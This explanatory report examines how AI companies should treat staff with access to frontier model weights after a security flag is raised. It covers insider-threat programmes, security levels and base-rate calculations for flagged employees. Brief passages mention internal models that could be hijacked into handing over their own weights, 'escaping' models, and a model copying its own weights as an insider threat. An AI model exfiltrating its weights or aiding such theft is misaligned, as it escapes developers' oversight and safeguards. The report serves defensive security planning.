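# How AI companies should handle staff with access to frontier model weights after a security concern is raised

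## What does it mean to hold model weights, and what is a security flag?

A large AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a short program that calculates with them. Training adjusts the weights using text and other data until the model can write, program or answer questions about chemistry. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other companies keep the weights of their most capable models secret, but some of their staff need access to store, run, test and improve the models. When somebody raises a security concern about one of these people, the company has to decide what access that person keeps before it knows whether the concern is valid. Nuclear sites, intelligence agencies and laboratories that handle dangerous germs have made the same kind of decision for decades. AI companies have less experience with it, and weights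 have some properties that make them awkward to protect.

### What a thief would get

Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the US research organisation RAND (2024), concentrated on the weights because they are the product of all the expensive parts of building a model, namely the data, the algorithms and the computing. By the estimates RAND quoted, the computing alone had cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A rival rebuilding such a model would have to pay for all of that again, whereas a thief needs only computers to run it on and a knowledge of its architecture (how the weights fit together), which the weights themselves may reveal. RAND put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments in which models process text).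 These figures are two years old, but making a model costs so much more than running one that the point does not depend on the exact amounts.

Stolen model weights are harder to contain than most stolen data, because they are a finished product and the company cannot recall them. A bank whose card numbers leak can cancel the cards, and a thief who steals designs still has to build from them. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, took files about the company's data centres. ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google* quotes a document from the case in which he proposed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform, which would have taken money and time.

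A stolen copy of the weights also escapes the developer's safeguards. A developer can close a user's account, log requests, block questions about pathogens or withdraw a model only while the model runs on machines the developer controls. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) treats theft of weights separately from sabotage and misuse inside the company for this reason. An adversary with a copy can retrain the model to remove its safety training, use it for AI research or misuse it on a large scale, and the developer will see none of it. A stolen model loses commercial value as newer ones overtake it, but an old model may still be good enough for making a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack.

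### Who can copy the weights

In this report, a weight holder is anyone who can read, copy or change model weights, or control access to them, either directly or through the systems around them. Job titles are a poor guide to who meets this definition. Different kinds of access let a person do different things with the weights.

| Kind of access | Who typically has it | Can this person copy the weights? |
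|---|---|---|
| Reading the stored files | Some researchers and storage engineers | Yes, directly |
| Running code on machines that load the weights | Engineers who train or serve models | Often; it depends on whether the code can reach the raw numbers and send them out |
| Administering the login or encryption-key systems | Security and IT administrators | Indirectly, by granting access to themselves or to somebody else |
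| Using an unrestricted internal model | Testers, researchers, some contractors | No, unless the model can itself reach the files |

Staff who run code alongside the weights are the hardest to classify. Most of them don't need the weights themselves. RAND observes that most uses of a model don't require flexible read access to the full weights, so a company can provide a copy-resistant interface that lets staff use the model without being able to take it. Without such an interface, permission to run a program may amount to permission to copy the weights. The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, and a transfer that large should be visible on a network, which helps the company detect copying. RAND also notes that an engineer can memorize the architecture and leave with it.

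Administrators are easy to overlook when counting who has access to weights. Someone who runs the login system may never open a weight file, and so will not appear on a list of people who have, but can grant permission to open one. Anthropic's 2025 safety policy partly addressed this by counting as a "sophisticated" insider anyone who had standing access to systems that process weights or could request time-limited access. Cloud companies make the count harder still, since they own many of the machines and employ the technicians who maintain them.

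Access to a company's code is different from access to its model weights. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, a Reuters report published by The Indian Express, says that anyone at OpenAI who could open its main code repository could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones outside their own work. OpenAI says the repository does not contain the weights. If so, a programmer there may know a great deal about a model and still be unable to take its weights.

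People in the last row of the table are not strictly weight holders, but they matter because companies keep "helpful-only" versions of their models, without the usual safety filters, for testing and research, and a person can do harm with one of these without taking a copy. Something close to this happened at Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets a program send requests to a model. They used models outside their assigned work, though nobody took weights. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, running without the filters that block dangerous biological requests.

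The line between using a model and copying it is also not entirely firm. Delaney and colleagues point out that internal models often have access to sensitive systems, including model weights. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* concludes that a malicious insider could hijack a well-behaved model and have it hand over its own weights. An employee without permission to open the weight files may thus direct a program that has permission, and a company that checks only the employee's permissions will miss this.

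### Has anybody stolen weights?

No public source has confirmed a theft of weights from a leading AI company's guarded systems. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented case as of December 2025, and none appears to have come to light by early December 2026. RAND counts one case, arguably two, in which a leading model "irreversibly leaked": Meta's in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral, which became public in 2024. According to press accounts of the time, both companies had already given the models to selected outsiders, and a recipient passed them on. Weight holders also have their copy by permission, so the event to worry about with them is this kind of leak rather than a break-in.

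In two incidents in 2026, outsiders reportedly got into AI companies' internal systems, though neither account mentions weights. The Indian Express reported that in July three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI broke into the ChatGPT accounts of OpenAI employees and reached some internal systems, including the main code repository. In October a start-up called Cathedral Systems said it had hacked Anthropic and gained access to internal chat channels where staff discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic described the data as including business contacts and basic account records. In both cases the public has to rely largely on the parties' own word for what the intruders could see. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* covers unverified accusations that the two Chinese companies used distillation, in which a developer trains one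 model on the answers of another. Distillation can reproduce some of a model's abilities without access to its weights.

The absence of reported thefts is weak evidence of safety, because the victim of a careful theft may not notice it, and a victim who notices may have reasons to keep quiet. On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times*, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic stood at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels. Reuters could not verify the report, according to its account in Daily Sabah, *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. A Greek summary, Newmoney's *Financial Times*, explains that the rating means security is adequate against ordinary criminals but inadequate against capable states, and that it is an estimate of resilience, not a finding that a theft has happened. More relevant to staff access, Anthropic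 conceded in its August risk report that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders, according to Mehta (2026), *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*.

### Insiders and flags

An insider is an employee, contractor or partner whose authorised access could do harm, on purpose or by accident. Insider risk is the possibility of that harm. Every weight holder is an insider from their first day at work, including the many who will never do anything wrong, so calling someone an insider is not an accusation. Delaney and colleagues divide the risk into means, motive and opportunity. The job provides the means and the opportunity, and a company can learn much about both from its lists of models and permissions, but it has to infer motive.

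A security flag is a recorded concern that a particular person may be a security risk. Gossip over lunch becomes a flag when somebody writes it down and passes it to the people responsible for handling such concerns. An alert that a server has sent out a large file becomes a flag when somebody links the transfer to a person, and that link can be wrong. The Hacktron researchers broke into real employees' accounts and worked through them, so an alert about the researchers' activity could easily have pointed to those employees.

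Flags come from several places:

- **Automated alerts.** Monitoring software picks up an odd download, a login at a strange hour or a transfer to a private account.
- **Colleagues.** Somebody notices a thing out of place. On 30 September 2026, according to The Tribune's *Saudi National OpenAI engineer arrested for installing covert audio device*, OpenAI staff found a recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. At that moment they had a device and no suspect; camera footage and search records later led investigators to an engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan.
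- **The person concerned.** An employee tells the company about a debt, a mistake with a file or an approach from a foreign recruiter. Since the employee could have said nothing, a company that punishes such reports should expect fewer of them.
- **Outsiders.** An outside tip in April 2026 was what alerted Anthropic to the contractors with the API key.
- **Background checks,** before hiring or at intervals afterwards.

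A flag's subject matters more than its source. Some flags concern the handling of data, such as files copied to a private account, and the company can usually check these against its own logs. Others concern conduct, such as entering a room without permission or lending a colleague an access badge. A third kind concerns contact with a foreign government or company, and a fourth concerns money trouble or a personal crisis. These last two kinds describe a pressure that an employee might be under, not an act. Most people with debts or relatives abroad steal nothing, so an investigator who confirms such a flag has learned very little about the risk.

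A flag is different from an allegation, which is a claim that a person did some specific thing. A flag may or may not contain an allegation. A disciplinary charge is the employer's formal statement that the person broke a rule and may face a penalty. It opens a procedure and proves nothing by itself. A finding is a conclusion about what happened, reached by someone with the authority to decide, after looking at the evidence and hearing the person's answer. Criminal law separates similar stages. Federal agents arrested Alfozan on 9 October, nine days after the recorder was discovered, and prosecutors charged him with intercepting or trying to intercept oral communications. National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* reported that the allegations had yet to be proved in court and that the authorities had not publicly established that a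 foreign government took part.

The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* records that Google questioned Ding in December 2023, prosecutors charged him in March 2024, and a jury convicted him in January 2026, after an eleven-day trial, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. The verdict came about two years after the flag, which is longer than any company can leave a question of access open.

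### Two ways to be wrong

One error is to let a thief keep access. When Google's investigator asked Ding about his uploads in December 2023, ABC News reports, he answered that he had wanted evidence of his work and had no intention of leaving. Less than a week later he booked a one-way ticket to Beijing, and soon after that he resigned by email. A quicker response that December would have prevented little of the damage. According to HuffPost's *Ex-Google Engineer Charged With Stealing A.I. Secrets For Chinese Companies*, the indictment dated the uploads of more than 500 files between May 2022 and May 2023, so most of the damage was at least seven months old when Google questioned him. Ding took about a year to collect his files, but a person who can read a model's weights needs to copy them successfully only once.

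The other error is to remove an innocent person. The company loses somebody who understands its systems, and the removal can end that person's career, because only a handful of employers do this work and news of a removal spreads among them. Colleagues who see it happen learn not to disclose their own debts and awkward acquaintances. How often a company makes this error depends on how many flagged people are real threats, and the company will rarely find out whether it made the error in a particular case. If it takes access from an innocent engineer and no theft follows, the result looks the same as a theft prevented. A thief left in place may eventually be discovered, as Ding was. A company that learns only from the mistakes it can see will therefore tend to become stricter, whether or not the evidence justifies it.

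## What does an insider-threat programme contain, and what have AI companies built?

An insider-threat programme is the staff, rules and monitoring an organisation uses to prevent, detect and handle harm by insiders. The US government has published a detailed model. In October 2011 President Obama signed Executive Order 13587, which requires every federal agency that uses classified computer networks to run such a programme. The order also set up the National Insider Threat Task Force to write minimum standards and check whether agencies meet them. A presidential memorandum added the standards in November 2012. The Task Force's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* (2011) contains both texts.

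Private companies that handle classified material for the government have to run similar programmes. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) supervises these contractors, and its *Insider Threat* sets out how it plans to assess their programmes under five headings: management, training, access to information, monitoring of users, and analysis and response. Model weights are not normally classified, so these rules do not govern how an AI company handles them, but people writing standards for AI companies have borrowed from the rules.

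### The parts of a programme

Under the minimum standards, the head of each agency appoints a senior official who is responsible for the programme. This official writes the policy, requests money and staff, and reports every year on what the programme achieved and what hindered it. The official has to consult the agency's lawyers and civil-liberties staff.

The people who do the daily work come from several departments. Control PM-12 in SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls for a programme with a "cross-discipline insider threat incident handling team" (text reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *PM-12 Insider Threat Program*). The team needs several disciplines because each department sees only part of what a person does. A security analyst may notice that an engineer copied a large file late at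 night. The engineer's manager may know that the copy was an assigned job, and the personnel department may know that the engineer resigned that morning. Either fact would change how the analyst interprets the copy.

In its notes on PM-12, NIST gives particular weight to personnel records because some insider crimes follow a long period of disgruntlement or quarrels with colleagues. It also warns that using these records could raise serious privacy concerns. The SL5 Task Force's *Insider Threat Program* reprints the notes in full.

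Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute have studied insiders since 2001 and collected more than 3,000 cases. In *Common Sense Guide*, Gardner, Horneman and colleagues (2021) list fourteen components of a programme, including a confidential reporting channel, training, legal review and a response plan with a timeline for every action. They have observed the fewest difficulties in programmes that report directly to the head of the organisation or that person's deputy. Programmes under a personnel department tended to become programmes for managing people, and those under an IT department concentrated on tools and data. Gardner and colleagues also recommend a small core team, because each additional member might reveal that an inquiry is under way.

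Their collection contains only cases in which a court convicted the person or found them liable. It therefore has a lot of information about how insiders steal but very little about how often investigators suspect the wrong person, which limits its use for assessing flags.

Agencies must also be able to monitor what people do on classified networks, and every cleared employee signs an acknowledgement that the agency may use the results against them. The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) advises programmes to keep the detailed rules that trigger alerts secret from everyone outside the programme, especially IT staff, because IT departments have the most people with wide access. Some programmes have supervisors, colleagues or outside staff review the analysts who do the monitoring. Keeping these rules from technical staff would be awkward for an AI company, because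 the engineers best able to build monitoring for its training systems are often weight holders themselves, and the monitoring has to cover them.

Employees with clearances receive training within 30 days of starting work or getting access, and every year after that. They learn how foreign intelligence services recruit people, which behaviour to report and where to report it. The agency must provide a secure electronic channel for reports. The executive order also forbids agencies from using these programmes to detect or deter lawful whistleblowing.

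### From a report to a referral

Many agencies send reports and alerts to a central office called a hub. Staff there first triage these, checking that the information is correct and finding out the circumstances. For a large file transfer, they would check whether the account's owner made it and whether anybody had approved it. If the concern passes the agency's threshold, some programmes open a preliminary inquiry, which the hub's staff or a separate office of trained investigators may carry out.

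After the inquiry, the hub refers a serious matter to the FBI or another body with powers to investigate. Lesser matters go to security, personnel, the inspector general or the employee assistance office. The assistance office helps staff with personal problems, so it suits flags about debt or a family crisis. The hub follows each case to learn how it ends.

Agencies have to write down how they record each case and which approvals staff need before moving to the next step. The National Insider Threat Task Force says most programmes also set time limits for inquiries, but it doesn't propose a specific limit.

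Much of this happens without the employee's knowledge. Gardner and colleagues recommend hiding the inquiry from the suspect. If investigators need one accountant's login records, for example, they should request the records of the whole accounting department and another team, then pick out what they need. Regular random audits also help, because they make a request for records less noticeable. Secrecy protects both the evidence and the employee. Gardner and colleagues point out that nobody can fully take back an allegation, and that people who heard it will remember it even after the inquiry clears the employee.

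### Access during the inquiry

None of these steps determines whether the person can still open the files during the inquiry. The minimum standards define a response as finding out whether a threat exists and "activities to mitigate the threat". Suspending someone's access would count as mitigation, but the standards contain no rule on when to do it, for how long or on whose authority. The Task Force's 2024 chapter on responding to reports, which is otherwise quite detailed, has none either. *Designing and Implementing a Cyber Insider Threat Mitigation Program* (Trzeciak, 2024) lists the points at which a programme needs a threshold, such as opening an inquiry, referring a case to investigators and requesting prosecution, but does not include restricting access. Gardner and colleagues do want every organisation to define precisely which authorities decide the outcome of an incident, but they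 let the organisation choose them.

A likely reason for the gap is that the government handles access separately. Federal employees need a security clearance to see classified information, and Executive Order 12968 governs who may get and keep that access. An insider-threat programme can therefore pass its results to people who already have rules for deciding about clearances. AI companies usually have no equivalent system, so a company that copies only the insider-threat programme can collect information about a person but still has to create rules for deciding whether that person keeps access.

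Keeping an inquiry secret makes it harder to restrict access, because an engineer who loses access to a model will guess that something is wrong. A company that wants to watch quietly therefore has to leave the access in place. This may be acceptable when a suspect is taking documents a few at a time and investigators want evidence for a trial. It is much riskier with weights, because a single successful copy completes the theft.

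The opposite danger, overreaction, gets less attention in this literature. One exception is the *Insider Risk Mitigation Framework* from Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), which makes investigation and discipline a separate component of a programme, partly to minimise disproportionate action.

### What people have proposed for AI companies

The RAND study that supplied the cost figures for training also introduced the five security levels now used to rate AI companies. Each level is a set of measures meant to stop one class of attacker. Level 1 consists of ordinary precautions that work only against amateurs. Level 3, according to the commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap*, is meant to disrupt attacks by criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 5 is meant to stop the most capable states, and it includes measures that were not yet feasible when RAND wrote the study.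 RAND estimated that an amateur might have less than a 20 per cent chance of finding and exploiting an existing weakness in the software around a model, while the most capable state might have more than an 80 per cent chance.

RAND included insider-threat programmes in a short list of measures that companies should adopt first. In May 2024 it judged that none of these measures was in wide use and that companies could adopt them all within a year.

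Insiders thus first appear on the scale at level 3, roughly where the *Financial Times*'s sources placed OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026. Anthropic's admission about sophisticated insiders is a reason for caution about that placement. "Insider" covers both a contractor who copies files to a memory stick and an administrator who works with a foreign intelligence service, and a company may be able to stop one but not the other. The levels also measure only resistance to attack, so a company could reach a high level and still treat flagged employees badly.

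The SL5 Task Force is named after level 5, the top of RAND's security scale. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a project with over 50 participants, including decision-makers from AI companies, data-centre operators and national-security figures. The Task Force says it wants AI companies to be able to reach level 5 within six months of choosing to. Its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first version, 0.1, released in March and last updated in June. The standard has 43 controls, written as additions to NIST's catalogue, and concentrates on buildings, hardware and staffing that companies would have to plan years ahead.

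The SL5 Task Force divides staff into five sensitivity levels according to their access, and its version of PM-12 increases monitoring with the level. At the bottom two levels, the company makes periodic criminal-record checks and audits accounts. At the top, it intensively monitors activity inside the most restricted systems. Vetting increases less with the level. The Task Force's *Personnel Screening* calls for repeating the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest, or sooner if the person moves to a more sensitive job or monitoring reveals a concern. Most of the extra protection at the top would therefore have to come from monitoring. The Task Force regards vetting at the highest levels as unsolved, and one of the two approaches it is developing depends on help from the government.

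Its PM-12 also directly links a concern to a person's access, which the federal standards don't. When risk indicators emerge, escalation triggers "protective actions including access suspension". The effect depends heavily on what counts as an indicator. On a broad reading, an engineer who tells the company about a debt would lose access for disclosing it. The Task Force leaves the thresholds to a separate document. The control doesn't specify who orders the suspension, how long it can last or how access is restored. AI companies helped to develop the standard, but that doesn't mean any of them has adopted it.

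The European Union has gone further in getting companies to sign up. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) presents a voluntary code, published on 10 July 2025, that developers can follow to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it, and xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, which applies to the most advanced models.

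That chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), defines insiders more broadly than the American documents do. Its definition of insider threats covers hostile operations by people, AI models or AI systems with access to sensitive resources, as well as accidental leaks. A model that copies its own weights out of storage counts as an insider threat. So does a hostile member of senior management, which complicates the advice to have the programme report to the head of the organisation. If the flag concerns the chief executive or somebody close to them, the team needs someone else to report to, such as the board.

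The Code is more exact about outsiders. It describes the non-state attackers it covers as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals spending several months and up to €1 million on one operation. Its definition of insider threats has no comparable measure, so two companies could both claim to guard against insiders and mean quite different things by it.

ASIS International, an association of security professionals, counts four requirements in the Code for dealing with insider threats, beginning with background checks on employees and contractors. These checks help a company decide whom to trust with access, but they are less useful when a colleague raises a concern about an engineer who passed one three years ago. The Code also requires companies to inspect data centres and other sensitive workplaces for unauthorised people and devices. OpenAI's experience with the recorder behind the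 television suggests that companies should inspect executive meeting rooms too.

### What the companies have built

Many AI companies have publicly promised to protect model weights. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a research organisation that tests AI models, finds that 11 companies' safety policies cover weight security. But these promises may not cover staff. A company could keep much of its promise with encryption and locked rooms and still have no agreed way of handling a security concern about an employee.

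SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI had separated teams from one another's code and data, required fingerprint scans for sensitive laboratories and cut parts of its systems off from outside networks. The company had also hired Dane Stuckey, a former head of security at the software company Palantir, and put a retired general, Paul Nakasone, on its board. In the same year, however, OpenAI laid off members of the team that protected its weights and other software from theft. Wccftech's *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft*, which relays another outlet's report, adds that OpenAI confirmed the change and said it was adjusting to a wider set of threats as it grew.

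This may have been a reorganisation or a retreat, and the published facts don't show which. The difference matters because fingerprint scanners and separated networks reduce the number of people who can take something, but a company still needs investigators to interview employees and find out whether an alert has an innocent explanation.

By October 2026, an OpenAI spokesperson had told the *Wall Street Journal*, in a story that Mint republished, that the company maintains a security team with experience in physical security, insider risk and information security. That description leaves out how many people are on the team and whether they can restrict a colleague's access on their own authority.

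The same story describes OpenAI's training on espionage, citing people familiar with it. In one scenario, a spy with a child befriends an employee at a San Francisco playground and asks about work. OpenAI tells staff not to wear its logo outside the office, to fit privacy screens to their laptops on public transport, and to wipe whiteboards after meetings in case somebody has recruited the cleaners as spies. Some sessions cover seduction. Employees at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings.

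This training mainly covers approaches by outsiders and should lead to more reports. But an employee who reports the stranger at the playground is also reporting their own contact with a possible foreign agent. The story covers at length how to recognise an approach, but not what happens to the person who reports one.

Some of the outside experts quoted in it believe the companies are behind. Aviv Nahum, who runs a start-up that sells tools for detecting insider risk, argues that the usual approach is to verify who someone is and then trust them, which misses people who become a threat later. He has a product to sell, but his argument is sound, and Linwei Ding's year of uploads at Google fits it. Randy Watt, whose firm carries out security assessments, claimed that one caught spy means "half a dozen" more, but offered no evidence.

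The Ding case shows that Google had one working part of an insider-threat programme, an investigator who could connect uploads to an employee and question him.

AI companies may well have written procedures for flagged staff that they don't publish. Keeping some of the contents secret is sensible, because a thief who knows what file size triggers an alert will send smaller files. The US National Insider Threat Task Force recommends that agencies classify their monitoring plans, but the government's rules on who runs a programme, what it must record and whom it must consult are public. An AI company could likewise keep its triggers secret and tell staff who may suspend their access, how long a suspension can last and how they can respond. This wouldn't help a thief avoid an alert, and an engineer who has had a strange conversation at a playground would know what to expect from reporting it.

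## How likely is a flagged person to be a real threat, and how sure must a company be?

Most people a company flags as security risks will be innocent, even if its method is fairly accurate, because real threats are rare. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre calls malicious insider activity "relatively rare" and attributes most insider breaches to staff who were trying to get their work done. Before acting on a flag, a company therefore has to estimate how likely the person is to be a threat and decide how high that likelihood must be to justify cutting their access or firing them.

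### From a flag to a probability

Suppose that an AI company has 5,000 staff and that five of them would steal weights if they could. Its monitoring software raises an alert for 80 per cent of real threats and, by mistake, for 2 per cent of everyone else. These numbers are invented, but they assume fairly accurate software. The software flags four of the five threats and about 100 of the other 4,995 employees. Only four of the roughly 104 flagged people are threats, so the chance that any one of them is a threat is about 4 per cent.

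Bayes' theorem gives the answer for any set of numbers. Let b be the base rate, which is the share of real threats among all staff. Let s be the share of threats that the alert catches, and f the share of harmless staff that it wrongly flags. Then:

probability that a flagged person is a threat = (s × b) ÷ (s × b + f × (1 − b))

With b = 0.001, s = 0.8 and f = 0.02, this comes to 0.0385, or just under 4 per cent. The probability is low because the software would flag about 100 of the 4,995 innocent staff, along with four of the five guilty ones. A manager who overlooks this may hear that the software is wrong about only 2 per cent of innocent staff and conclude that a flagged engineer is 98 per cent likely to be guilty.

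The flag is still informative, because it raises the engineer's chance of being a threat almost fortyfold from 0.1 per cent. For an employee without a flag, the chance falls to about 0.02 per cent, although one of the five threats is in that group.

Changing the assumptions one at a time shows which of them matter most.

| Assumptions (5,000 staff) | True flags | False flags | Chance that a flagged person is a threat |
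|---|---|---|---|
| 5 threats; alert catches 80%, wrongly flags 2% | 4 | 100 | 4% |
| Same, but the alert catches every threat | 5 | 100 | 5% |
| Same, but the alert wrongly flags only 0.2% | 4 | 10 | 29% |
| Same as the first row, but 50 threats | 40 | 99 | 29% |
| Same as the first row, but 1 threat | 0.8 | 100 | 0.8% |

Catching a larger share of real threats hardly changes the chance that a flagged person is one. Cutting false flags by 90% makes that chance about seven times as high, so a company that wants to rely on its alerts should reduce false flags first. It can't do much about the base rate, the share of staff who are real threats, and it doesn't know what that rate is.

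### The polygraph calculation

The US government ran into this problem when it tried to screen the staff of its nuclear laboratories with polygraph (lie detector) tests. According to the Congressional Research Service (2003), a law of October 1999 expanded an Energy Department programme from about 800 employees to 13,000, and the number grew to about 20,000 a year later. Some laboratory staff kept objecting, and in 2001 Congress asked the National Academy of Sciences to review the evidence.

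The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) worked out what would happen if a government tested 10,000 hypothetical employees, ten of them spies. The council assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, and considered two ways of setting the test.

| Setting of the test | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Share of those failing who are spies |
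|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive, to catch most spies | 8 of 10 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| Strict, to avoid false alarms | 2 of 10 | 39 | 5% |

The real results would be worse. The council drew on 57 studies of polygraph accuracy, all of specific incidents, typically mock crimes, and judged that they almost certainly overstated how accurate polygraphs are in the field. Screening is harder still, because the examiner has no particular event to ask about.

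If the same 0.90 test were given to 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty, between 83 and 98 per cent of those who failed would be guilty. The share is higher only because more of the people tested are guilty. The National Research Council extended its conclusions to any diagnostic method of similar accuracy, so they would also apply to monitoring software that is no more accurate.

It advised treating a failed screening test only as a reason for a detailed investigation, never as grounds for action against the employee. It was equally concerned that officials at several agencies believed a pass cleared the employee of suspicion, when a pass gave them very little new information.

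### Some flags are worth more than others

The 4 per cent figure comes from one invented alert. To assess other kinds of flag, a company can use the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common a sign is among threats than among harmless staff. For the invented alert, the ratio is 80 divided by 2, or 40. The odds that an employee is a threat start at 1 to 999, and multiplying them by 40 gives 40 to 999, which is the same 4 per cent.

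Signs of personal trouble have low likelihood ratios. If every real threat had recently been through a crisis, but so had one in five of everyone else, the ratio would be 5, and a crisis would raise the chance that someone is a real threat from about 0.1 per cent to only 0.5 per cent.

*Reducing Insider Risk*, from Britain's CPNI (now the NPSA), describes a review of insider acts from the UK and overseas that looked at what the insiders had in common. According to the NPSA's *Ongoing Personnel Security* (2014), employees who had no malicious intent when they joined committed three-quarters of the acts in the study, and many had been in the organisation for some years. A background check at hiring would have found little in most of these cases.

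According to the same guide, no single indicator is ever likely to identify an insider reliably. Even a cluster of worrying behaviours may well have an innocent explanation. The guide lists bereavement, debt, friction with colleagues, disillusionment and ethical concerns among the circumstances that can make someone vulnerable, and most people experience several of these during their careers.

Like the Carnegie Mellon collection of court cases, the British study covers only people who had committed an insider act. It therefore can't show how often harmless colleagues display the same signs, which is half of the likelihood ratio. NPSA acknowledges in its training course, *Insider Risk Mitigation Digital Learning*, that not everyone who shows the warning pattern becomes a threat.

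At the other extreme, there are acts that an innocent person would hardly ever commit. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, spied for Moscow on and off from 1979 until his arrest in February 2001. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003), he regularly searched the FBI's case system for his own name, his home address and the sites where he exchanged packages with the Russians. Suppose one spy in five did something like this, and one loyal employee in 10,000. A spy would then be 2,000 times as likely to do it, and a single discovery would raise the chance of guilt from 0.1 per cent to about 67 per cent. The system could record such searches for review, but the FBI didn't check the records unless somebody had already alleged wrongdoing.

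NPSA reports that the British study found similar neglect elsewhere. Some organisations didn't regularly use their own audits, and in others one department knew about troubling behaviour and didn't tell the rest.

Investigators can combine several signs by multiplying their ratios, but only if the signs are independent. An engineer who works late before a deadline may set off one alert for the unusual hour and another for a large transfer. Both alerts have the same cause, so multiplying their ratios would count the same evidence twice.

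A known theft raises the starting probability. If someone has certainly copied the weights and only ten people could have done it, each of them starts with a 10 per cent chance of being the thief, and an alert with a likelihood ratio of 40 raises the flagged person's chance to about 82 per cent. These figures hold only if the list of ten is complete.

### How sure is sure enough?

Whether 4 per cent is enough depends on what the company proposes to do. Let p be the probability that the person is a threat. If they are, the action averts an expected loss L, and if they are innocent, it costs C. The company should act when the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost:

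p × L > (1 − p) × C

Rearranging this gives the threshold, p*, above which acting is worthwhile:

p* = C ÷ (L + C)

L is the damage a theft would do, multiplied by the chance that the action prevents the theft. If a theft would cost $1 billion, and cutting a real threat's access has a one-in-ten chance of preventing it, L is $100 million. C should include the harm to the employee as well as the company's own costs, or the company will set the threshold too low.

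For an interim restriction, L might be $100 million and C $0.2 million, which covers a few weeks of disrupted work and an unpleasant experience for the engineer. The threshold is then 0.2 per cent, and a 4 per cent chance that the flagged engineer is a real threat is well above it.

Dismissal needs a separate calculation. The restriction has already removed most of the danger, so L should include only what dismissal adds, such as ending the person's contact with colleagues who still have access. Suppose this extra benefit is worth $5 million, and dismissing an innocent specialist would also cost $5 million in lost expertise, legal claims and damage to the person's career. L then equals C, so the threshold is 50 per cent.

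For the 104 flagged employees, the restrictions would cost the company and the 100 innocent people about $20 million and prevent an expected $400 million in harm. Dismissing all 104 afterwards would cost another $500 million and prevent only another $20 million in harm. A credible reason for concern can therefore justify a short restriction, but dismissal on security grounds requires evidence that the person is more likely than not to be a threat. Because only about 4 per cent of the flagged employees are threats, investigators would need new evidence that is at least 25 times as common among threats as among innocent staff. Governments have legal standards for clearance decisions, but a company has to choose its own.

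The low threshold for restrictions is justified only while they do little harm. The National Research Council, citing an official review of FBI security, reports that the CIA once had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases. These led to the "practical suspension" of the officers involved, sometimes for years, which devastated morale. A restriction that lasts for years harms an innocent person nearly as much as dismissal, so it should require nearly as much evidence.

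An inquiry that finds nothing also lowers the probability that the person is a threat. If an inquiry would find proof against a real threat four times out of five, but finds none, the probability falls from 4 per cent to 0.8 per cent. A second, equally good and independent inquiry that also found nothing would reduce it to 0.16 per cent. That is below the threshold, so the company should restore the person's access.

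### Arguments against the calculation

With a large enough L, the formula justifies restricting almost anyone. In the example, raising L to just over $200 million lowers the threshold to 0.1 per cent, which is the chance that an employee picked at random is a threat. Under the formula, the company should then restrict all 5,000 people without waiting for a flag. Anyone who thinks a stolen model could help make a biological weapon will set L far above $200 million.

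This conclusion is partly right. The company should remove unneeded access from all staff before anyone is flagged, which costs little and avoids accusing anyone. It could give researchers an interface that lets them use a model without copying it, or require two people to authorise any export of the files. Such limits also reduce the benefit of restricting someone later. If an engineer can no longer copy the weights alone, restricting her after a flag may avert an expected loss of only $2 million. The threshold for restricting her then rises to 9 per cent, so a 4 per cent chance that she is a real threat justifies an inquiry but no restriction.

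It is wrong to assume that C stays at $0.2 million per person however many people the company restricts. Some staff need their access to do any work, and restricting all of them at once would shut the company down. Some administrators will also keep dangerous access whatever the controls, because they run the controls, so L remains high for them. Even so, the National Research Council reached a similar view about government laboratories and said that policies that rely less on screening employees "should be welcomed".

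Measures that apply to everyone may also discourage theft. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General reports that Hanssen told his debriefers he "would never have done it" if he had thought the risk of detection was very great. After the CIA spy Aldrich Ames was arrested in 1994, FBI security managers asked for random polygraph tests, but the bureau's leaders refused, largely because they worried about false positives. According to the National Research Council, three tests in 15 years would probably not have caught Hanssen in time. The tests might have deterred him, but his own account of what would have stopped him is weak evidence.

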